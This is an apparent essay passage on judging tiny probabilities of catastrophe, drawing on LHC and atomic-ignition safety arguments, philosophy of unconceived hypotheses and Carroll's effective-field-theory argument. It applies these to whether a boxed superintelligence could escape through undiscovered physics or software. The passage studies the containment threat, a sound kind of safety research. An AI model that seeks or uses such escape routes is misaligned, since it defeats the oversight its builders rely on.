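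Ord and colleagues apply their method to the first group's argument, which took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, far above the risk it was supposed to bound. They also cite a flaw that others found in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The earlier assessments had ignored that nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet. This example is weaker than they suggest if, as argued above, people may count their own survival as evidence.

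The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised the same fear about microscopic black holes, which it could produce according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. Cosmic rays give only partial reassurance. Some hit the atmosphere with collision energies above 100 TeV, compared with 14 TeV at the LHC, so they must already have produced anything the LHC could. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving extremely fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay and grow.

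Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, close the gap with a series of arguments, each needed only if the previous one fails. Basic quantum principles imply that such a black hole would decay almost instantly. If it didn't, it would usually carry an electric charge, and matter slows charged objects down. The Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, yet both have survived for billions of years. The remaining danger is a black hole that is stable but loses its charge. That combination is odd because the process that would remove the charge rests on principles like those behind the decay.

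Giddings and Mangano then suppose that even this happens. The outcome depends on the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than the ordinary law predicts. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. But astronomers know of such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Wherever something is uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assume the worst, taking the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They conclude that there is no significant risk.

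Several arguments are much better than one if they can fail independently. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, would all fail only one time in a million. But if all three share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000. Kent noted this difficulty for RHIC, where the bounds drawn from nature relied partly on the same theory as the theoretical arguments. Giddings and Mangano reduce the overlap by basing their last argument on how matter behaves at distances where physicists have tested the laws thoroughly. Someone who builds a box can also combine arguments, but has no evidence comparable to the survival of old stars, because there is no natural record of boxed superintelligences.

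Ord and colleagues admire this construction but do not think it settles the matter. They suppose that society would accept an experiment with up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the LHC argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. The chance of disaster if the argument is unsound would then have to be below 0.15%, and they say nobody has shown that it is. Requiring someone to show this seems too demanding. If the figure should be close to what a well-informed physicist would believe without the argument, many physicists would put it far below 0.15%, though they would be relying on judgement. The collider has since run without disaster, but that was the likely outcome whether the risk was one in a million or zero.

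*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. That may be a fair value for $P(X \mid A)$, but it can't be a sensible one for $P(X)$, because arguments of this quality would have to fail less than once in $10^{40}$ attempts, unless disaster was already almost as unlikely without them.

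### Igniting the atmosphere

The best-known calculation of this kind concerned the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, examined the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Horgan's interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

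Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test, as Los Alamos report LA-602. A reaction can spread only if heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately overestimated the rate by assuming that nuclei with enough energy reacted whenever they touched. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At extreme temperatures, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat the air that much. The abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The three ended the report by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental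 basis.

That caution was reasonable. Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo got its yield wrong by a factor of two to four. An error that large would have exceeded a margin of 1.6 if the other assumptions had been less pessimistic. In this case, later work supported the argument. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reaction, which turned out to be less probable than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with modern methods and even more exaggerated reaction rates. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported that a 375-megaton explosion would set off reactions that died out after adding less than 2.5% to its energy, and called ignition "completely impossible".

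Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction had no bearing on ignition, so the conclusion still held, but three experts looking for dangerous reactions in air had not listed everything a bomb would do to it.

People often attach a probability to this story. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. As Kent recounts it, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent found no estimate in LA-602, nor any basis for deriving one. In 2000 he put the puzzle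 to Bethe, who suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he apparently never corrected it. Either way, the figure did not come from a calculation. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless took it as a model and urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control.

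Bethe rejected the idea of giving ignition a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, as Nautilus reports. He was right, but Bethe said Compton had not seen the calculations, and someone in Compton's position in 1945 had to decide how far to trust a physicist who relied on reaction rates nobody had measured.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

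Scott Alexander named this difference in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines a statistical model that gives the incumbent in an election more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside the argument should be much lower for someone who knows nothing else about the election, because programmers write bugs and analysts misunderstand their data far more often than once in a billion times. Bethe spoke from inside an argument that Compton had to judge from outside.

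One objection is that this reasoning would justify doubting everything. Nobody can prove with no chance of error that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that tiny probabilities can be trustworthy, because running a lottery depends on them.

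The formula shows why lotteries are different. Suppose an argument gives a ticket a one in ten million chance of winning, but the argument might be unsound because somebody may have rigged the draw. Nothing suggests that they rigged it in favour of this ticket, so even if the argument is unsound, the chance of winning is still about one in ten million. Doubt about an argument raises the estimate only if the event is more likely when the argument is unsound. This is usually true of a box, because a superintelligence that wanted to get out would look for exactly the kind of mistake that makes a safety argument unsound. If it didn't want to get out, most mistakes would do no harm, and the box would be more like the pencil.

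*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related worry, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, then anyone who describes a large enough harm can apparently forbid anything. The paper replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't answer the objection when a safety argument has brought the estimate down to one in a million.

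Ord and colleagues also apply this doubt to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the right answer is one in a million still gives a total of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. So someone who mostly rejects their reasoning should still move their estimate a long way towards one in a million.

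### What AI did to expert beliefs in 2026

Retractions and dosing errors are evidence of how often people make mistakes that others later notice. In 2026, AI settled several questions on which experts already had firm opinions, which provided evidence about mistakes that people had not noticed.

Some of those opinions were wrong. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but hard to find by brute force. In October OpenAI published a way to multiply two $n$-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which most experts had believed was the limit.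 In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which algorithms were affected.

AI also confirmed important beliefs. OpenAI's October results included proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, and of the claim that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these results in the post *The Mathocalypse*. In November mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had helped to find.

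Four of these beliefs were overturned and three were confirmed, but we can't estimate from them how often confident experts are wrong. The cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and experts were not equally sure of all of them. They were divided on the Unique Games Conjecture, for example. More importantly, none of the four overturned beliefs was a proved theorem. Two were conjectures, one was a presumed limit, and the cryptography relied on the assumption that certain problems are hard. The main evidence for that assumption was that clever people had failed to solve them.

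If the safety argument for a box relies partly on the assumption that "nobody has found a way to do this", then 1 in 1,000 is probably much too low an estimate of the chance that the assumption fails against a superintelligence. Several percent might be more reasonable, although the 2026 cases are too few and too unrepresentative to give a precise figure. The cryptographic result is the closest parallel, because a more capable attacker found weaknesses in systems that people were relying on. It applies mainly to the software channel.

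Even an undisputed theorem may have little bearing on a particular box. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This leaves open whether any one program can be contained, just as many individual programs obviously halt although no algorithm can decide halting for all of them.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to physics. A single counterexample, however contrived, refutes a conjecture, but a physical theory can be false and still be accurate enough to use. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, and a law of physics that was wrong by as little as the supposed limit on multiplication would be good enough for almost any safety argument. Physicists have also tested their main laws in enormous numbers of experiments, whereas the support for a conjecture is often a list of checked cases and a sense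 that it ought to be true. For both reasons, established physics would probably fail a box's builders less often than the failures of 2026 suggest. The successes don't carry over to physics either. An AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by reasoning alone, but it couldn't establish that nature contains no further way to send a signal without evidence from experiments.

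## Whether undiscovered physics can be given a probability

An experiment can rule out a particular particle or force, but Cohen's statement about the true laws of physics also covers particles and forces that nobody has described. It is less clear what an experiment can show about those. Philosophers of science faced this problem long before anyone proposed boxing an AI, because any list of rival theories may leave out the true one.

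### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists divide their credence among the theories that somebody has seriously put forward and a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all those theories are false. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Shimony traced the idea of a limited list of theories back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Without a catch-all, the credences in the listed theories must add up to 1, so a person whose list contains only false theories is certain that one of them is true.

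The difficulty arises in updating on new evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that known physics includes every way of getting a signal out of a particular box, and let $C$ be the catch-all hypothesis that there is some other way. Revising the odds between them after evidence $e$ requires the likelihood ratio, $P(e \mid C)/P(e \mid H)$.

Suppose $e$ is a search for unexplained signals that finds nothing. Physicists can work out $P(e \mid H)$ from the known noise in their instruments, and might get 0.95. But nobody can work out $P(e \mid C)$, because $C$ doesn't specify what the other way is or whether these instruments would detect it. If they would miss it, $P(e \mid C)$ is also about 0.95 and the odds stay the same. If they would almost always detect it, $P(e \mid C)$ might be 0.001, and the search cuts the odds on $C$ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

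Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that this term is intractable because calculating it would require predicting the future history of science. He suggested comparing the listed theories only with each other, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. That is good advice for someone choosing between two theories of light, but a box builder needs the term to compare known physics with the catch-all.

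The prior $P(C)$ is also a problem. Shimony thought the catch-all should not get a number. In 1992 John Earman considered giving it a probability from which each new theory would take a share, but he worried that later theories would get less and less. If the catch-all starts with 10% and every new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about 1 in 10,000, however good it is.

People can sometimes notice that the true hypothesis is missing from their list by checking whether all the hypotheses on it predict worse than they should. A forum comment, *How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis 'all-other-hypotheses'*, takes up this check, which Yudkowsky suggested. Present physics passes it extremely well under ordinary conditions, but the check can only reveal a missing theory that affects something people have already measured.

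### Theories that nobody had thought of

The history of science suggests giving the catch-all a lot of credence. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence about as well as the accepted ones, and that later scientists adopted. Present scientists are presumably in the same position. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes this problem of unconceived alternatives as a combination of two older arguments, that the evidence never singles out one theory and that most past theories turned out to be false.

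Some philosophers reply that there are far more scientists today than in 1850, and they are better equipped, so they overlook less. That is probably true, but a superintelligence might search much further than they have. Chakravartty prefers to believe only the parts of a theory most closely tied to what experiments detect, because later theories tend to keep them.

A box builder needs even less than that, because a theory that turns out to be false, as Newton's mechanics did, may still predict what happens in the box accurately enough.

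Radio is a more worrying precedent. A builder in 1850 might have sealed a room against light, sound and electric currents without knowing about radio waves, which pass through brick and can be produced without unusual energies. Heinrich Hertz made them in the 1880s with equipment that fitted on a table. The older theories remained accurate for what people had already measured, but radio waves provided another way for a signal to get through the wall. Anyone who trusts a sealed room today needs a reason to think they are less likely than that builder to have missed something.

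### Two ways to make room for new theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. They keep the catch-all, but write its prior as an unknown $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the probability it gives to the evidence as an unknown $x(e)$. With listed theories $H_1$ to $H_N$,

$$P(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(H_i)\,P(e \mid H_i) + \tau\,x(e).$$

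Nobody can calculate this sum, so none of the theories has a definite probability after the evidence. But when one listed theory's probability is divided by another's, $P(e)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(H_i \mid e)}{P(H_j \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(e \mid H_i)}{P(H_j)\,P(e \mid H_j)}.$$

In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests are positive. The chance of that is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ in a clean kitchen and $0.2^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ in a dirty one. If the inspector started with equal credence in both, a dirty kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. But five positives are unlikely even in a dirty kitchen, so the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives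 certain. With equal priors again, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

The new hypothesis's prior comes out of $\tau$, and the ratio between the two old hypotheses stays at 3.2 million. Most of the time the inspector can reason as if the truth were on the list, bringing back the catch-all only when a new hypothesis appears. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that this gives only conditional beliefs about what is probable if the list is complete.

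Wenmackers and Romeijn's method gives no number for the box. The builder wants to know $\tau$, the probability that the list is incomplete, but the method lets $\tau$ be anything between 0 and 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that even a radical sceptic whose $\tau$ is close to 1 could use it.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject the rule that the ratios between a person's old credences must stay fixed when they learn of a new hypothesis. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light. When they learned of special relativity, a theory they had never considered, they changed their relative confidence in those old hypotheses, and it was not irrational to do so. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows formally that when somebody discovers a new dimension of possibility, a natural extension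 of Bayes's rule places almost no constraint on their new credences.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all covering everything unknown is well defined. To understand "everything else", a person would need some idea of the full set of possibilities, and they don't have one. *Beyond Uncertainty* allows a more modest "subjective catch-all" for a broad class of possibilities that a person expects they might later be able to spell out. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She would go ahead in every scenario she can describe, but she refuses because of what she might have missed.

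Her credence can be partly inferred from her refusal. Suppose going ahead would gain 1 unit of value in the scenarios she can describe, and she would count an unforeseen disaster as a loss of 1,000. If she refuses because of that risk, she must think the chance of such a disaster is at least about 1 in 1,000. An observer could estimate a builder's credence in the same way from whether they switch the AI on. But this estimate only describes what the person believes, and the method places no limit on what they may reasonably believe.

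There are two other proposals for getting a number. Steele and Stefánsson mention one by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who base the probability of the catch-all on how often a person has overlooked things in the past. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes starting with a list that includes every reasonable hypothesis. Each gets a prior of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, so a hypothesis that takes 100 bits gets about $10^{-30}$. These priors are definite in principle, but no program can compute $K$ in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Nobody could add up the priors of all the hypotheses under which a signal gets out.

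### Carroll's case for a complete everyday physics

Unlike these proposals, the physicist Sean Carroll's argument relies on facts specific to physics, and it reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know all the fundamental laws that matter for everyday objects. He expects them to discover more particles and forces, and dark matter alone shows that something is missing. But he thinks these discoveries will make no difference to tables, brains or computers.

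Carroll relies on quantum field theory, which describes particles as vibrations of fields that fill space. The version he calls the Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields. Physicists treat it as an *effective* theory, meaning that they use it only below some energy per particle, the cutoff $\Lambda$. Unknown physics above the cutoff can affect what happens at a lower energy $E$ only by shifting constants that physicists have already measured and by adding terms that shrink as powers of $E/\Lambda$.

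Particle accelerators have tested the Core Theory up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts (eV) per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few eV, and a proton in a bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. Taking $\Lambda$ as $10^{11}$ eV, $E/\Lambda$ is $10^{-10}$ at 10 eV, so an extra term that depends on its square is about $10^{-20}$. By contrast, physicists could not tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail. It might have broken down for strong gravity, very weak gravity or high speeds, and they could only find out by observation.

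There might also be undiscovered fields that matter at low energies. Carroll addresses this possibility using crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. Suppose an unknown particle X can affect an electron by exchanging another particle, Y, with it. Then an electron and its antiparticle must be able to annihilate into a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X, and the probabilities of the two processes are related. So if X affects ordinary matter strongly enough to be important, physicists should be able to make it by colliding ordinary particles.

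Physicists would notice X even if it left no track. At the Large Electron-Positron Collider near Geneva, they measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays. Each extra kind of light particle would give the Z another way to decay, which would shorten its life. The result implied 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, close to the three known kinds. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about $4 \times 10^{10}$ eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves interact so weakly that, by his estimate, only about one interacts with a person's body in a lifetime. Much heavier particles could have gone undetected in colliders, but they can't be common, because astronomers' measurements of dark matter allow at most about three particles of $10^{11}$ eV in each litre of nearby space.

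A field could also be too weak for anyone to detect its individual particles and still add up to a noticeable force, as gravity does. Physicists look for such a "fifth force" by measuring the pull between objects made of different materials. Ordinary matter consists of electrons, protons and neutrons, so a new force could act on it in only a few ways. Using results published in 2009, Carroll finds that any new force with a range of a millimetre or more must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. At a range of a micrometre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, which is still only $10^{-27}$ of the strength of electromagnetism. Even at a range the size of an atom, the limit is about a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism.

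This is the difference between a builder now and one in 1850. Radio waves act on ordinary matter through electromagnetism, an extremely strong force by these standards. If Carroll's assumptions hold, physicists would already have found any other force like it.

Carroll asks whether new physics affects everyday life, but a signal might need a much smaller effect. Neutrinos hardly affect anything, yet in 2012 physicists at Fermilab used a beam of them to send a short message through 240 metres of rock. They needed a large accelerator to send it and a detector weighing well over a hundred tonnes to receive it. A faint force makes both sending and receiving harder, because the sender has to disturb the field and the receiver has to respond to it. If each of these is a million times harder than with electromagnetism, the signal is a trillion times weaker. So Carroll's limits make an accidental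 or easy channel very unlikely, but they don't prove that no signal could get through.

### What the argument assumes

The reasoning holds only if nature at low energies follows the rules of quantum field theory. Carroll cites Steven Weinberg's argument that this follows from quantum mechanics, relativity, the independence of widely separated events, and the existence of particles at low energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Carroll also assumes that the numbers multiplying the extra terms are neither huge nor tiny, which is true in the cases physicists can check.

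Carroll lists ways the assumptions might be false. The one most relevant to a boxed AI is a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that the same electrons, protons and neutrons produce it in a human brain but not in a cantaloupe. Experiments on lumps of metal would miss such a force. He knows of no careful study of the possibility and sees little reason to take it seriously. He is probably right, but a superintelligence might put matter into arrangements that nobody has tried.

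The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in the blog post *Physics of Everyday Life* (2019), asked whether leading thinkers in almost every period would have said the same thing as Carroll. The ancient Greeks probably thought they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. Carroll can answer that an effective field theory, unlike those earlier theories, specifies its own limits. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) supports this answer, arguing that the present theory would remain valid where experiments have tested it despite discoveries at higher energies, even the failure of quantum field theory there.

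In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022), the philosopher Laura Ruetsche argues that this kind of reasoning makes the old sceptical worry "retreat a level" without removing it. Physicists show that a wide range of possible high-energy theories would look the same at low energies, but the true theory might be outside that range. *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the physicists partly by appealing to the scientific evidence. That evidence is very good, but the catch-all has reappeared as the hypothesis that the truth is outside the whole family of theories physicists have surveyed.

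Other critics question particular steps. Ruetsche's *A Problem of Scale* identifies a part of the usual reasoning about energy scales that might be too weak to support the explanation physicists base on it. Adlam's *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) explores the possibility that large things do not depend entirely on small ones, in which case testing the small ones would not settle everything. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) criticizes an earlier version of Carroll's argument, in which he wrote that non-physical minds acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". Much of modern physics could still be right if there were such an exception, or a small undiscovered effect in a box, so the general success of physics is weaker evidence against such an effect than the specific searches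 are.

Grant and Quiggin's proposal allows a rough check. According to Carroll, the last discovery in fundamental physics to be put to technological use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle, in 1947. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 79 years without another such discovery, gives a 1 in 81 chance of one in the next year, or a little over 1%. This is far too high as an estimate of escape, because hardly any such discovery would get a signal out of a box. The record also reflects the work of human physicists with accelerators, and nobody knows how many years of their work a boxed superintelligence would be worth. But a record of this length is too short to justify a figure like one in a billion, which only the physics itself could support.

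### A signal that no wall can stop

Gravitational waves show how far apart the existence of a channel and its usefulness can be. Einstein predicted these ripples in space in 1916, and they pass through any wall. A physicist in 1900 who said that no unknown effect could carry energy out of a sealed room would have been wrong. A rod of mass $M$ and length $L$ that spins about its middle at angular speed $\omega$ emits gravitational waves with power

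$$P = \frac{2}{45}\,\frac{G M^2 L^4 \omega^6}{c^5},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. For a rod of 1 kilogram and 1 metre turning at 100 radians per second, or about 16 turns a second,

$$P = \frac{2}{45} \times \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 1 \times 1 \times 10^{12}}{2.42 \times 10^{42}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-42}\ \text{watts}.$$

If gravity comes in quanta, as most physicists expect, the rod emits one about every 550 years. Spinning it ten times faster, close to the speed at which a strong steel rod would break, multiplies the power by a million, but only to about $10^{-36}$ watts.

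So the physicist in 1900 would have been right about the room despite being wrong about the laws of physics. Cohen's statement has the same ambiguity. It is probably false if it means that no unlisted route exists, but much more plausible if it means that no unlisted route carries a usable signal. The formula also covers only one mechanism. A spinning rod's ordinary gravitational pull on nearby objects also varies, and this effect is far larger, so even a correct calculation can leave out the most important route.

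### Multiplying the factors

The parts of this worry may be easier to judge separately. If an AI is trying to escape, four things must be true for the worry to hold, and each probability below is conditional on the earlier things being true. The two columns give illustrative values for someone confident in the box and someone cautious, and neither set is absurd.

| Condition | Confident | Cautious |
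|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered physics exists that could carry a signal through the walls | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It has a large enough effect at the energies in the box | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| The AI can infer it from inside | $10^{-3}$ | 0.3 |
| The AI can use it to get out | $10^{-3}$ | 0.3 |
| Product | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The products differ by a factor of about 1.6 billion. The two people almost agree about whether such physics exists, and most of the gap comes from multiplying moderate disagreements.

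It would be a mistake to estimate each factor on its own and then multiply, because the factors are not independent. They could all be high for the same reason, namely that physicists are badly wrong about something. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and that each of the last three factors is then 0.5. Otherwise each is 0.001. On average each factor is about 0.006, and multiplying three of those gives about 2 in 10 million. But the correct probability is

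$$0.01 \times 0.5^3 + 0.99 \times 0.001^3 \approx 0.00125,$$

which is nearly 6,000 times higher. As with Ord and colleagues' formula, almost all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the experts are wrong.

There is also some dependence in the other direction, because an effect that no laboratory has detected is probably hard to infer from inside a box and hard to use. Anyone who ignores this will set the last two factors too high.

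Splitting a risk into factors can bias the estimate downward even when people remember that the factors are connected. People hesitate to say 99%, and ten factors of 90% multiply to only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each about 50%, which came to roughly 2%, and Trump won. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, though one upset doesn't prove that 2% was too low. People may also hesitate to give a factor a probability as low as one in a million, which would bias the estimate upward, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

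A chain also leaves out routes that skip one of its steps. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an automated search for an oscillating circuit had produced one that worked by picking up radio waves from a nearby computer. The search program contained no theory of radio. An AI might likewise find an effect by trial and error without inferring it first, in which case the third factor would not apply.

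Carroll's evidence bears mainly on the second factor. If quantum field theory holds in the box, the searches for new particles and forces rule out almost any effect that a computer could use. The factor then depends mostly on the chance that the theory fails there. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that such a failure would let a usable signal through at 1 in 100, gets $10^{-5}$ for the factor. Both numbers are judgements, but physicists can at least argue about them with evidence.

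If the confident and the cautious person both accept $10^{-5}$ for the second factor, their products become $5 \times 10^{-12}$ and $8 \times 10^{-7}$, which still differ by five orders of magnitude. Nearly all of that gap comes from their disagreement about what a superintelligence could infer and do from inside a box, and no search for new particles or forces can narrow it.

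## How reliable intuitive estimates of tiny probabilities are

Searches for new forces can't show how likely a superintelligence is to work out an unknown effect from inside a box, so someone has to estimate that probability by intuition. Researchers can check such intuitions against the right answer when it is available, and otherwise they can at least check whether people give the same answer twice.

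### How the form of a question changes the answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and successful forecasters for the chances of various global catastrophes. It put similar questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, according to the institute's report, which the blogger titotal quotes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

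The institute then gave the same group a different form that listed about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Although nobody had given them new information about extinction, their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

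At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by a huge factor. Titotal thinks the cause is anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay near a number the person has just seen. The examples of the lightning and the president may have pulled the answers down. But asking for percentages may have pushed the earlier answers up, because people seldom see a percentage below 1. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

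Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a later survey in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. This time the institute left the least likely events off the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger could not tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, their numbers are closer to a way of saying "very unlikely" than to estimates of a specific probability.

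Arguments seem to change people's estimates much less than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about whether AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The audience was self-selected and already worried, and people may have had good reasons to change their minds. Still, it would be worrying if the layout of a form affected estimates so much more than hearing an evening of arguments.

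When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview, the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or successful forecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, and many of their members had already settled on a figure, so the form would probably affect their answers less. But even a thousandth of the effect on the public would change an estimate by a factor of 600. Anyone who asks a physicist for the chance of escape through unknown physics should therefore ask in more than one way.

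Asking people about a tiny probability may also change their estimate of it. Morris, writing with the institute, describes a long-known pattern in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it once asked to think about it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* also cites studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. So a builder who has never asked about unknown physics may be treating the risk as zero, and may give too high a figure once somebody raises it.

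Modesty can have a similar effect. Titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence that there won't be one would be arrogant, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in From the New World, objects to the common assumption in debates about AI that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% chance. The chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion. This is a good reason to reject a fixed minimum, but these estimates assume the coins are fair, so they need the same allowance for a mistaken assumption as a safety argument does.

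### Physicists' error bars

Physicists usually publish a measurement with an error bar, which estimates how far off the value might be. If the error bars are right, a 98% interval should miss the true value 2% of the time. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared older measurements with later, more accurate ones.

According to a summary on Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% intervals, when only about 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes one exception to this overconfidence. Measurements of a ratio between two versions of the ohm agreed so closely that, given their stated errors, the chance of such agreement was only 1 in 200. The physicists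 may have been steering towards the answer they expected.

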